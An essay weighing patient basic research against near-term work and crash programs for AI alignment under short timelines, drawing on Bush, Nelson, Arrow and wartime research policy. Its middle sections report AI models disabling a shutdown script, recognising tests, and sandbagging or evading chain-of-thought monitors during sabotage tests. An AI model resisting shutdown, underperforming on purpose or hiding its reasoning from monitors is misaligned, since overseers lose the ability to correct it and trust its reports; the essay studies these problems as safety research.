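# Short AI timelines and the case for patient basic research in AI alignment

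## The case for patient basic research, and what a deadline changes

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, including when they are more capable than people. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Forecasts of its arrival range from a few years to several decades away, and the view that it will probably arrive within a few years is called short timelines.

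Some alignment research studies today's AI systems, and developers may be able to use it within months. Other alignment research is closer to mathematics or philosophy. The usual example is agent foundations, the study of what goals, agency and rational choice are, which may have no practical use for decades. Since 1945, the standard defense of such work in any science has been that undirected research takes a long time to become useful, does so in ways no one can foresee, and is worth the wait. If short timelines are right, this defense may not hold for alignment, because the wait may be longer than the time available.

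### Bush's report of 1945

In November 1944 President Franklin Roosevelt asked Vannevar Bush, the engineer who directed the American government's wartime research agency, how the country could use the lessons of war research in peacetime. Bush replied to Roosevelt's successor, Harry Truman, in July 1945 with *Science The Endless Frontier* (Bush, 1945). Bush proposed that the federal government pay for basic research in colleges, universities and research institutes through a new agency with stable funds. The institutions would decide the method and scope of their research.

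Bush wrote that scientists do basic research "without thought of practical ends". It produces general knowledge of nature, which helps with many practical problems but may not completely solve any of them. Applied research supplies the complete solutions. Bush called the general knowledge "scientific capital", a fund that all practical applications draw on. If nobody added to the fund, industry could carry on for a while, but he expected its progress to stagnate eventually.

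Much of Bush's evidence came from the war. The US Army's death rate from disease had fallen from 14.1 per thousand in the First World War to 0.6 per thousand in the Second, and he argued that wartime medicine could advance so fast only because prewar basic research had left a large backlog of data. Many of the leading developers of radar had spent the prewar years studying the atomic nucleus. He thought that progress against cancer and heart disease would probably come from discoveries in unrelated subjects. He wrote that some fraction of basic projects was statistically certain to yield something useful, though nobody could predict the result of any particular one.

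Bush picked these examples after the fact, while asking for money. He did not count the basic research that had led nowhere or measure how long the successes had taken. But he was open about the need to wait, writing that basic research "ceases to be basic if immediate results are expected on short-term support".

Bush also had to explain why the government should pay for basic research. He expected companies to apply new knowledge to products they could sell, but he called basic research "essentially noncommercial" and did not expect industry to fund enough of it. By his rough figures, research spending by industry and government rose from $140 million in 1930 to $309 million in 1940, nearly all of it for applied research. Over the same years, spending by colleges and universities rose from $20 million to $31 million, while spending by endowed research institutes fell from $5.2 million to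 $4.5 million. Bush asked for about $10 million a year at the start, rising to perhaps $50 million after five years.

Carnegie Science, where Bush was president at the time, ranks his report among the most consequential documents in the history of American research policy. The report's influence on how people talk about science is easier to show than its influence on budgets. Congress debated the proposed foundation for five years, and in the meantime the National Institutes of Health and the Navy set up their own research funding. *Connected Horizons* (Gil, 2024) recounts that when the National Science Foundation opened, it had a much narrower remit and much less independence than Bush had wanted. The later successes of American science are therefore evidence for a mixture of curiosity-driven and mission-driven funding, and only partly for Bush's 1945 plan.

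### Why markets pay for too little of it

Bush asserted that industry would neglect basic research, and economists worked out the reasons over the next two decades. Richard Nelson's 1959 paper, *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research*, compared the value of research to society with its value to the firm that pays for it. A firm will pay only if it expects to earn back the cost. But the results of basic research are often useful mainly for other people's research, in industries where the firm does no business, so the firm earns nothing from that use. Nelson thought that only companies with a wide range of products could expect to use much of what they discovered. He added that a long wait for any commercial return will deter a firm worried about surviving the next few years.

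Kenneth Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, gave the argument its general form. He treated invention as the production of information, and found in it all three of the classical reasons why competitive markets misallocate resources:

- Indivisibility. A new production method costs the same to discover whether one factory uses it or a thousand do, and passing it on costs very little. The efficient price of existing knowledge is therefore close to zero, and at that price nobody profits from discovering more.
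- Inappropriability. The discoverer cannot collect from everyone who benefits. Arrow's example is a metal that turns out to resist heat. Each user of the metal ought to pay for the discovery, and so ought the next inventor who gets the idea of testing related metals. No workable patent law could trace all those debts.
- Uncertainty. Nobody can predict the output of research from the inputs, so investors who dislike risk stay away. Insurance would not solve this, since a researcher with full cover against failure has less reason to succeed.

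Basic research is, in Arrow's words, "especially unlikely to be rewarded", because its output is used only in further research, where its value is hardest to judge and to charge for.

Arrow also modeled who gains from an invention. Suppose a new method lowers the unit cost of a product from c to c′ in a competitive industry, and the inventor charges producers a royalty on each unit. Producers can always go back to the old method, so the price cannot rise above c. If the saving is modest, the inventor sets the royalty at the whole saving, c − c′. The price stays at c and the inventor collects the entire gain. If the saving is so large that a monopolist with cost c′ would choose a price below c, the inventor earns most by letting the price fall to that level, and consumers get part of the gain. The inventor's reward therefore falls short of the benefit to society only when the invention is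 radical. Arrow tentatively concluded that markets are biased against major inventions.

Like Bush, he thought the government, or some other body that does not depend on making a profit, should finance research. He was much less sure how large the budget should be. In principle a society should spend until another dollar of research does no more good than a dollar spent elsewhere, but he thought the most anyone could do in practice was estimate future returns from past ones.

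In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, Nelson (2006) looked back on both papers and stood by most of what he had written. But he gave up an assumption he had shared with Bush, that scientists do basic research with little awareness of its applications. The history of the transistor had changed his mind. William Shockley's team at Bell Laboratories built a semiconductor amplifier that worked, but not in the way they had predicted. Working out why led Shockley to new physical theory and a Nobel Prize. Nelson came to think that most modern science belongs to fields with practical problems at their center, such as oncology or computer science. In two surveys, industrial research executives mostly named fields of this kind as the academic fields that had helped them most.

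The political scientist Donald Stokes observed in *Completing the Bush Model* that Bush's phrase "without thought of practical ends" sounds like a definition of basic research, and that many readers have wanted it to be one. Little alignment research would meet that definition. People who study the mathematics of agency as alignment research, for example, do so because they want AI systems to be safe. But their work is like Bush's basic research in that nobody can say when, or whether, it will become usable.

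### What the patient model assumes

The policy that comes out of this tradition, the patient model, is to fund undirected basic research steadily and accept that its uses may come decades later. It needs four premises:

1. Nobody can foresee the uses of basic research.
2. Knowledge keeps, so a result can wait until someone needs it.
3. Scientists choose problems better than planners do.
4. A late benefit is still a benefit.

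The support for them is uneven. Nelson's 1959 paper illustrates the limits of foresight with the story of Louis Pasteur's chickens. Pasteur had accidentally given a batch of birds a weak strain of chicken cholera, from which they recovered. Not wanting to waste them, he later gave them a fresh culture that should have killed them, but they stayed healthy. He stopped his other work to find out why. By 2006 Nelson would have put the point more strongly, saying that in many cases the people involved had not even imagined the path that events took, so they could hardly have given it a probability. This is persuasive about single results but less so about whole fields, since the executives in the surveys had no trouble naming the fields that helped.

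The safest of the four assumptions is that knowledge keeps. Bush's backlog of medical data is one example. *The Economics of Crisis Innovation Policy* (Gross and Sampat, 2021) gives another, tracing the COVID-19 vaccines to earlier basic work on mRNA. Trained people are harder to keep in reserve. Bush complained that the country had been "living on our fat" during the war, and estimated that about 150,000 science and technology students had missed out on bachelor's degrees they would otherwise have earned. He warned that even if training began at once, the high-school graduates of 1945 would not finish graduate study before 1951. That six-year delay was tolerable then, but on short timelines a student who starts now might finish too late to contribute.

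Bush argued for letting scientists choose their own problems, which he called "the free play of free intellects". Arrow's reasoning gives this some support. Early in an inquiry, different lines of work look about equally promising, so it makes sense to start with a wide variety of studies and drop the less promising ones as information comes in. But a planner could fund that variety too. Bush credited government coordination with getting penicillin from the laboratory to large-scale production in a fraction of the usual time. He wanted freedom chiefly for discovery and was willing to let the government organize development.

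Nobody in this tradition spent much effort on the premise that a late benefit is still a benefit. Economists handle delay by discounting. Nelson defined the social value of research as the discounted flow of benefits from it. We can write this as the sum, over all future years t, of b(t)/(1 + r)^t, where b(t) is the benefit in year t and r is the discount rate. At a rate of 3 percent, a benefit thirty years away counts for about 41 percent of the same benefit today. A big enough discovery easily makes up for that reduction.

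### What a deadline changes

In the debate over alignment, the deadline is the date after which alignment research can no longer affect the outcome. People usually take it to be the arrival of transformative AI. They reason that a working method has to exist by then, because developers may be unable to correct systems that are more capable than they are and pursue the wrong aims. Medicine has no such deadline, since a cancer treatment that takes forty years to find comes too late for many patients but still helps people who fall ill afterwards.

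In Nelson's sum, a deadline in year T removes every term after T. If the deadline is ten years off, research with a payoff lag (the time from research to first practical use) of thirty years is worth nothing to alignment. Nobody knows T, so a more careful version multiplies each year's benefit by the chance that the deadline has not yet passed. Suppose the deadline has a 10 percent chance of arriving each year. A benefit five years away then keeps about 59 percent of its value before ordinary discounting, and a benefit thirty years away keeps about 4 percent. These calculations assume that research cannot help after the deadline. If people could still correct the first transformative systems after they arrive, research that pays off after the deadline would keep some of its value.

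Arrow's rule of thumb for budgets fails for the same reason. Past returns on basic research include benefits that took decades to appear, and a funder who expects a deadline cannot count on similar benefits arriving before it.

Gross and Sampat describe the general problem in their study of research during crises, which they define as immediate, extreme threats to human life, prosperity or freedom. In the worst crises, they write, "without short-run impact there may not be a long run". Nelson and Arrow did not consider this tension. The leaders of American war research had understood it, and they funded applied work because they believed the time for basic research was before a crisis. Bush, one of those leaders, saw no conflict between what he did in the war and what he recommended for peacetime. He wrote in his report that the country had, fortunately, "had the scientists—and the time".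 Much of the disagreement about alignment is over whether the field is now in the position of medicine in 1935 or in 1942.

The other three premises still hold under a deadline. It does not make it easier to foresee which theorem will matter, a result proved this year will still be true when someone needs it, and researchers know their own subjects as well as they did before. The case for public or charitable money also holds, and Gross and Sampat argue that a crisis strengthens it, because the benefits to society are larger and companies are even less certain of their reward.

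This leaves funders of alignment research with an awkward choice. To fund only work that will be ready in time, they have to predict what the work will be useful for and how soon, and the patient model began from the observation that people are bad at predicting what research will be useful for. If they instead back whatever good scientists find interesting, they can expect something useful eventually, but not necessarily before the deadline.

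One answer is to accept the risk of bad predictions and favor the research most likely to produce usable results in time. Another is a crash program, a concentrated, well-funded effort to reach one technical goal by a near date, accepting waste for the sake of speed. Defenders of long-horizon alignment research, which people alone would need many years or decades to make practical, would keep funding it, in part because AI systems may become able to finish it. Others would rather postpone the deadline by slowing or pausing AI development until the research catches up.

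## The view that alignment research must pay off before the deadline

The most direct response to a deadline is to do the work that will be ready in time. Marius Hobbhahn's *What's the short timeline plan?* (January 2025) tries to work out what that would mean in practice. Hobbhahn heads Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend and hides the fact. He wrote the post in a personal capacity, called it "low-effort", and hoped others would produce something better.

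### Hobbhahn's plan for 2027

Hobbhahn's median forecast was that by 2027 an AI system could replace a top researcher at an AI laboratory with no loss of performance. He expected AI companies to have between ten thousand and a million automated researchers a year later. He thought even people who disagreed with this forecast should give such a scenario at least a 10 percent chance, and that this was enough to require a plan.

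He complained that nobody had published a detailed plan. He knew of some lists of ideas and of AI companies' policies describing their safeguards for more capable models, but he thought these were not detailed enough given the stakes. He wanted the companies to publish their plans, leaving out secrets, so that governments and academics could criticize them. He imagined a company telling him that it expected to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, by 2027, and that it would carry out any plan he gave it that caused no more than three months' delay. He wanted to have a good plan ready to give such a company.

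Hobbhahn sketched a plan under pessimistic assumptions. Researchers make no major breakthroughs and have to work with better versions of their current tools, and governments sign no important treaties. He set two minimum goals. Developers must keep anyone from stealing their most capable models, and the first AI system that greatly speeds up alignment research must not be scheming successfully. If developers meet both goals, they can use that system to do the research that people had no time for. He imagined it doing a hundred years of human safety research in less than one. In his plan, human researchers therefore have a deadline before transformative AI arrives, because their methods have to be ready when AI systems take over the research.

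Hobbhahn sorted the work into two layers. He thought that any plan without the first layer would very likely end in catastrophe. It consists of:

- keeping models' written reasoning readable and true to how they actually reach their decisions;
- monitoring that reasoning, and what the models do, for signs of scheming;
- restricting models so that even one that is scheming can do little harm;
- finding out how scheming develops;
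- building tests to check whether the other measures work;
- improving computer and physical security.

The second layer is important but comes after the first. It includes better alignment training, a stronger safety culture inside companies and more openness about their plans. Hobbhahn also put fundamental research in this layer, such as interpretability, the study of how AI models reach their outputs. He wanted this research to continue, but wrote that with short timelines "figuring out the fundamentals first is too risky of a bet".

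He acknowledged that the plan gave no estimate of how much risk would remain, and that he did not know whether its safeguards would tend to fail together. He also noticed an inconsistency. He wanted companies to accept up to twice the cost in ordinary use, and five times in high-stakes use, to keep their models' reasoning readable, but a company that refuses to wait more than three months might refuse that cost too. The first reader to reply added that the plan assumed governments would not act in time.

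### The pragmatic turn in interpretability

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team went further and changed its own research. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a model's behavior from its internal computations, and the team had hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. The case for this was close to Bush's case for basic research. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a 2026 critique of the team's new direction, describes it as the view that understanding networks would eventually prove useful "in ways you can't specify in advance". But Robert Wiblin, who interviewed the team's leader, Neel Nanda, in July 2025, reported that Nanda had come to think the most ambitious version of the project was "probably dead". Late that year Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2025) explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* what they would do instead.

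Their main evidence was their experience with sparse autoencoders. These are small networks that break a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of them active at once, in the hope that people can interpret each one. The team spent much of 2024 on them and judged progress by how accurately an autoencoder could reconstruct the original activity from a few features. The scores improved, but nobody knew how good a score had to be or what a better one would allow researchers to do.

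The team learned more when it tried the features on practical tasks. It had predicted that a detector built from them would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary detector, but this was mostly false. The autoencoders did help researchers discover things they had not thought to look for. The team concluded that the method was useful, but not enough to justify how much the field was investing in it.

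Nanda and colleagues now begin with what they call a North Star, an intermediate goal that would help AGI go well. They then look for a proxy task, a measurable test on a current model that should track progress toward that goal. For example, if the goal is to detect hidden aims in future systems, one group can train a hidden aim into a current model and see whether a second group can find it. Researchers try the simplest methods first. They may also follow their curiosity, but they try to find out within two weeks whether a new direction is working, and to drop it if they see no sign of progress.

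In one project, the team studied why Google's model Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down. Without needing to look inside the network, the researchers found from the model's written reasoning that it was treating the shutdown as a conflict with its instructions to finish a task. Once they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

Nanda and colleagues' favorite example comes from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behavior had fallen to 0 percent, but the model had also become much better at recognizing tests. A team under Jack Lindsey found a pattern in the model's internal activity associated with being tested. When they subtracted it, the measured rate of misalignment rose to about 8 percent. Lindsey's team had derived the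 pattern from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that the subtraction could have caused some of the misaligned behavior rather than revealing it, though they doubt that it did.

Few people do this kind of work. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) puts the number at the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers.

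### Testing the argument

The argument for near-term work is that researchers have few working hours left before the deadline, results that come after it are worth nothing, and near-term work makes more progress per hour because it gets feedback from real systems. Nanda and colleagues rely less on the deadline than Hobbhahn does. They want their research to produce useful results within about ten years, but they would want quick feedback even if AGI were twenty years away.

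Researchers' time is scarce, but researchers are not interchangeable. A mathematician who stops studying agency may not be much use to a monitoring team, and Nanda and colleagues advise people to choose problems that suit their skills. Money can also buy more hours of research. In *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety* (2026), Hobbhahn argued that funders should encourage projects able to spend $100 million or more on AI labor for safety research. If AI systems can soon run most of the experiments, people might do better to spend their time on ideas. Hobbhahn's earlier plan suggested that researchers might do almost nothing but conceptual work and write a hundred project proposals for AI systems to carry out. He had not thought this through, but it shows that a shortage of time can favor conceptual work as well as experiments.

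Short timelines greatly reduce the value of slow alignment research but don't eliminate it, because nobody knows the date of the deadline. In September 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that he saw about a 50 percent chance of automated AI research by the end of 2028 (*Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, 2026). If we treat that milestone as the deadline and assume that the risk is the same every year, a result five years away keeps about a fifth of its value. By another estimate, short timelines cut the value of long-horizon work tenfold.

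Nanda and colleagues have a better reason to concentrate on the next few years. They think there is a substantial chance that AGI will arrive in two to five years, and that those scenarios are the most important to influence. Current models are also a better guide to the dangerous systems in those scenarios than to systems that arrive much later. This argument holds even if late results keep some of their value.

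The claim about feedback has the most evidence behind it. The DeepMind team worked on sparse autoencoders for months without learning much about whether they were useful, then got an answer by testing them on practical tasks. But measurable tasks can also mislead. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions of lying, which would do very well on a test made of such admissions but miss real deception. Similarly, Hobbhahn reported in a July 2025 research note that Apollo Research's tests for early signs of scheming had "limited predictive power" for its tests of scheming itself.

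Researchers may also not need a measurable task from the start. Lindsey's work on Claude began when his team wondered what would happen if they made the model act as though it were in real use. He told Nanda's team that he finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not particularly helpful along the way. Another project he supervised went on for a month or two without a clear goal before it found anything interesting. Nanda and colleagues attribute his success to good judgment and early access to new models, and doubt that most researchers could copy it. Still, their best example of pragmatic research came from free exploration.

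The conclusion that researchers should do near-term work drew its sharpest criticism in the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. A researcher who works on a theory of agency argued that nobody can say in advance how the most important discoveries will be useful. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin, before developing their theories, trying to predict how those theories would change the world and considering only plans that would work within ten years. He thought that much of the field had given up on understanding intelligence and settled for small improvements. Understanding intelligence had been the aim of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has since switched to campaigning for a halt to AI development. Other commenters replied that most progress comes from small improvements, and that these could greatly reduce the risk without ever "solving"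 alignment.

Nanda and colleagues accept that undirected research may produce the biggest discoveries, and they want part of the field to continue with it. They argue that too many researchers already choose it because they enjoy it, though they find it hard to tell how crowded the field's more ambitious projects are. Their argument is a reason for some people to switch to near-term work, but it would not justify stopping all other research.

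### When near-term methods stop working

A method that is ready before the deadline can still fail if it works on today's models but not on the stronger ones that follow. Nanda and colleagues expect that, if timelines are short, the first truly dangerous systems will look roughly like current language models. In *What's the short timeline plan?*, Hobbhahn also assumed no change in the basic design, although he allowed that models' reasoning might become unreadable. One reader objected that he dealt only briefly with alignment itself. The reader wrote that restrictions on a model work until they fail, and that monitoring helps only if developers stop using the models they catch scheming.

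The monitoring of written reasoning has already tested this worry. Many models write out their reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers can check these steps for signs of bad intentions. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*, several OpenAI researchers signed a 2025 paper that described this method as valuable but "fragile". OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, twenty months after Hobbhahn had put readable reasoning first on his list. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

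Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI's testers told it to avoid detection, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes got past them during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding messages in ordinary-looking text, and thinks the problem may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

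These results came mostly from tests in which people instructed the model to evade the monitors, so they show what Astra can do but are little evidence of what it tends to do. OpenAI considers Astra better aligned than Sol overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behavior. If the flags depended on reading the model's reasoning, however, some of that drop could have occurred because the reasoning became less informative. Monitoring still works, but developers have less reason to rely on it than they did a year earlier. The quick diagnosis of Gemini's shutdown problem also depended on readable reasoning.

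Commercial pressure could make this worse. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms AI safety experts* (2026), Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that runs information through the same layers of a network several times. The extra computation does not have to appear as text. AI safety experts were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Kokotajlo urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping reasoning open to monitoring.

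Defenders of near-term work can reply that people find such failures only by working on real systems. OpenAI could measure the decline because it had already built monitors and ways to test them. The history of models that recognize tests only partly supports this reply. Nanda and colleagues note that researchers had predicted the behavior for years but saw almost none of it before 2025. The prediction came from theory, but Lindsey's team found a partial remedy once the problem appeared in a real model.

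Waiting for real examples is risky if they arrive late. Nanda and colleagues regard deception in models that reason in strings of numbers instead of words as an extremely important problem. But they find it hard to study productively now because nobody knows what such models will look like, and they usually recommend waiting in cases like this. If the models appear a year before the deadline, researchers will have only a year to study them. The examples may also be dangerous. In July 2026, Axios quoted Hobbhahn as saying that a capable misaligned model would do harm before its release, during training or internal testing (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*).

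Hobbhahn has become more concerned about how long current methods will last. In December 2025 he told Wiblin that researchers might have only one to three years before models became too opaque for them to study scheming effectively. The following May his organization, Apollo Research, changed its priorities. *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) explains that tests of today's models "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do". Apollo still runs such tests, but its first priority is now to understand whether more intensive training will make future models scheme, and whether attempts to train the behavior away will fail. Hobbhahn's plan had put both kinds of work in its first layer. Apollo still works with real models, and says that the examples they now provide have made some of its questions much easier to study.

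He has not concluded that researchers should prepare for a long wait. In *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (2026), he warned that AI capabilities were outpacing alignment. In his call for $100 million grants, published that April, Hobbhahn also wrote that he thought funders should aim to spend between $1 billion and $50 billion a year on AI safety over the next two to three years.

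## The view that alignment needs a crash program

If funders spent as much as Hobbhahn suggested, alignment research would become a crash program. The researchers who switched to near-term work redirected their existing time, while supporters of a crash program want to fund many more hours of research before the deadline and pursue several approaches at once. The supporters' main precedent is what the United States did in the Second World War.

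### Research policy in a crisis

Nelson and Arrow explained why governments should pay for research. In *Crisis Innovation*, Gross and Sampat (2022) think that a government in a crisis must also decide how many rival methods to fund, and whether to build a factory before anyone knows that the product works. Economic models of innovation often leave out such choices. They say governments normally use research policy to produce gains that markets would miss, but in a crisis they use it to limit losses.

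Their example is the agency Bush ran during the war, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD). It began in June 1940 as a committee of eight people. In *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, Gross and Sampat (2022) report that its budget was $6.2 million in the first year, $39.6 million in the second and $142.5 million in the third. By October 1941 its research had involved 78 percent of the country's top physicists and 52 percent of its top chemists. It spent $536 million in total, or over $9 billion in 2022 dollars.

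Gross and Sampat pick out five features of how OSRD worked:

- It concentrated on applied research and chose its problems together with the military.
- It put quick results ahead of cost. It hired contractors that already had the staff and equipment, and often let companies keep the patents on their inventions.
- It coordinated researchers. In the search for malaria drugs, for example, it shared out thousands of compounds so that laboratories covered them all without needless duplication.
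- It funded rival methods when nobody knew which would work.
- It helped to get inventions into production and into soldiers' hands.

Radar was its largest program. Physicists already knew how to send out radio waves and detect their reflections, but the equipment was too primitive for the very high frequencies the military needed. In the autumn of 1940 a British mission brought over the cavity magnetron, a device that generates microwaves. That November about twenty scientists started work at a new laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), months before MIT had a final contract. By January they were testing radar sets on the roofs of university buildings, and the laboratory eventually grew to nearly 4,000 people.

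Its scientists had expected to hand working models to manufacturers and move on. But few companies knew how to make radar, so manufacturers sent engineers to the laboratory to learn, and its scientists followed their designs through to production. Scientists also went to the front, because soldiers who tested new equipment by themselves often misused it or drew the wrong conclusions. By 1945 the military had bought more than $3 billion worth of radar.

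Researchers at Oxford had purified penicillin in 1939 but could not make enough to test it on people. OSRD backed two methods of producing more. One group of American laboratories tried to work out the molecule's structure and synthesize it, while other companies tried to get more of it from the mold that produces it naturally. OSRD persuaded reluctant companies to join the second effort, passed information between them and arranged exemptions from antitrust law.

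The natural method won easily. Output rose from 40 million units a month in 1942 to nearly 650 billion in June 1945. One patient needed about a million units, so monthly output went from enough for about 40 patients to enough for nearly 650,000. The chemists working on synthesis had promised results within months, but they did not succeed during the war. Their work may even have slowed natural production, since companies allegedly hesitated to build plants that a synthetic drug could make obsolete.

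Some of OSRD's research produced useful results too late for the war. The chemists' findings contributed to new kinds of penicillin in the 1950s. The malaria program tested more than 14,000 compounds in animals and produced an excellent drug, chloroquine, but not in time to help. American troops used atabrine, a prewar German drug, once OSRD's studies had shown it was safe and effective.

OSRD is a single, successful case. People who ran it wrote much of its history, and Gross and Sampat warn that these accounts may reflect the writers' own policy aims. They also leave open whether other crisis programs have failed and, if so, what can be learned from them.

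OSRD's leaders left basic research for peacetime, except where the possible benefit was very large, as with atomic fission. One of them, James Conant, the president of Harvard, wrote in 1947 that "the basic knowledge at hand had to be turned to good account". Gross and Sampat think the most important open question is how to tell which fields a government should build up in normal times, when nobody can predict the next emergency. Many alignment researchers believe they already know which emergency to prepare for, but they are less sure how much time they have or what basic knowledge they will need.

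### How much to spend

Gross and Sampat think a government in a crisis should err on the side of spending too much, because overspending usually does far less harm than spending too little. They call this an asymmetric loss function.

Suppose a problem will take an unknown amount of money, n, to solve, and a government has to choose its budget, x, in advance. Every dollar above n is one dollar wasted. Every dollar below n causes k dollars of harm. Adding a dollar to the budget saves k dollars if n turns out to be larger than x, and wastes one dollar otherwise. The government should therefore keep adding money until

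k × P(n > x) = P(n ≤ x),

which happens when the chance that the budget is big enough reaches k/(k + 1). If a shortfall does no more harm than waste, so that k = 1, an even chance of having enough is the right target. If a shortfall is nine times as harmful, the government should spend enough to be 90 percent sure.

For people who think misaligned AI could kill everyone, k is enormous, and the rule implies they should spend almost without limit, so its assumptions need close scrutiny. The model assumes that every extra dollar produces progress, but money cannot speed up every kind of research. It also assumes that overspending is merely wasteful, while critics of crash programs for AI think extra spending could be dangerous. Gross and Sampat acknowledge that in practice nobody knows the shape of the costs and benefits.

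### The arithmetic of parallel approaches

Funding several rival approaches to alignment in parallel raises the chance that at least one works. Suppose that each of five approaches has a 20 percent chance of working, independently of the others. The chance that all five fail is 0.8^5, or about 33 percent, so the chance that at least one works is about 67 percent. A funder who could pay for only one approach would have a 20 percent chance of success.

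But approaches to the same problem often share assumptions. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that all five depend on something false, in which case none can work, and that otherwise each has a 40 percent chance of working. Each approach still has a 20 percent chance of success overall, but the chance that at least one works is now 0.5 × (1 − 0.6^5), or about 46 percent. Adding more approaches of the same kind helps little, because the chance that at least one works cannot exceed 50 percent.

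Funders in this position should look for approaches that do not share the assumption, even if they are less promising. A sixth approach like the first five would raise the chance of success from 46 percent to about 48 percent. A sixth with only a 10 percent chance of working would raise it to about 51 percent if it did not depend on that assumption.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, looked for weaknesses that current methods share. If ten safeguards each have a 10 percent chance of failing, the chance that all of them fail is one in ten billion if they fail independently, but 10 percent if they always fail together. Dung and Mai were interested in developers who use several safeguards at once, but the same reasoning applies to funders who back several lines of research.

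Dung and Mai compared seven alignment methods against seven conditions that might make them fail. Three of the methods are cheap and fit easily into the way companies already train models:

- reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers;
- a version in which another AI system gives the ratings;
- weak-to-strong generalization, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model.

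These three share almost all their weaknesses. For example, all of them could fail if models learned early in training to pretend to be aligned, or if judging an answer were not much easier than producing it.

Other methods have different weaknesses. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict but have no goals of its own. Dung and Mai think it avoids most of the seven problems but has a high "safety tax", meaning that developers would have to accept less capable systems or higher costs. They doubt that private companies would accept this, because they would risk falling behind, but suggest that a well-funded public project could. They also see promise in combining two methods with a lower safety tax. In debate, AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. Representation engineering finds and changes the internal activity that corresponds to concepts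 such as honesty. If the two methods are compatible, they would together cover nearly all of the seven problems.

These judgments cover a small selection of methods, and Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. But a public program could use them to do something more specific than add money to research that companies already favor. It could fund approaches that would still work if the companies' shared assumptions turned out to be false.

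### Proposals for a safety project

The best-known proposal of this kind came from the economist Samuel Hammond, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023). Hammond wanted the American government to make the leading AI companies take part in a joint project with five functions:

1. Coordinate the companies, which would disclose their plans in confidence and agree on safety rules.
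2. Build secure government data centers with no connection to outside networks.
3. Require the companies to work together on alignment, and to train and test risky models in those data centers.
4. Give outside researchers access to large models so that they could study how the models work.
5. Provide computers on which the government could train models for its own use.

Companies could carry on with low-risk work. They would have to accept audits for models somewhat more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, and do the most dangerous research in government facilities. Hammond also wanted researchers to deliberately train some models to behave badly, to learn how such models fail.

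He thought "several billion dollars" would be enough to train models well beyond what companies could afford to build, giving the government an early look at their dangers. He put the cost of the Manhattan Project at $24 billion in today's money and the cost of training GPT-4 at no more than $200 million. His budget would have covered at least ten such training runs. But to stay years ahead of the companies, the project would have to spend more whenever they did.

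Chris van Merwijk imagined a later and larger effort in *Manhattan project for aligned AI*, without claiming that it was likely or desirable. In his scenario, leading AI scientists start to take the risk seriously only when AGI is months or a few years away. A government or another body then spends tens or hundreds of billions of dollars to build an aligned AGI first, with dozens of the best scientists in charge.

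Van Merwijk thought such a project would fail if it began then. Too few leading scientists would want to join, and those who did would disagree about what the problem was. The field also had no roadmap, and he doubted that even forty highly motivated scientists with ample money could solve alignment in a few years. Conceptual progress is hard to speed up by dividing the work among more people.

He concluded that it would be useful beforehand to do research that makes the danger clearer, so that scientists will join and agree on the problem, and research that narrows down the possible ways to build aligned AI until a large team can develop one quickly. The first obstacle has shrunk since he wrote. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Shafi Goldwasser, a leading theoretical computer scientist, now advise a government-backed alignment fund. The second obstacle is a reason for supporters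 of a crash program to fund conceptual research now, even if they expect the program itself to concentrate on applied work. One reader suggested that this obstacle might also be avoided if clear evidence that an AI system was dangerous persuaded governments to enforce strict security worldwide, because the project could then take thirty years instead of five.

More recent proposals differ over how to organize the work. The technology entrepreneur Judd Rosenblatt called for a Manhattan Project that would pursue many neglected approaches to alignment at once, but he gave no budget and did not name the approaches. His article, *How Trump can make AI safe*, appeared in the Las Vegas Review-Journal around the time Donald Trump returned to office. *Funding the AI alignment institute, a Manhattan project scale for AI alignment* instead proposes a single institute with hundreds or thousands of researchers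 and as much computing power as the top AI companies have.

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, published proposals for smaller projects in *The Launch Sequence* (2025). One would have the Department of Defense organize teams to find and remove hidden dangerous behavior in AI models. Another would be a sprint to protect AI systems from theft by foreign governments. A third would map a mammal's brain, partly in the hope of making AI more robust. In January 2026 the institute asked for more ideas and offered to help find money and leaders for the best ones.

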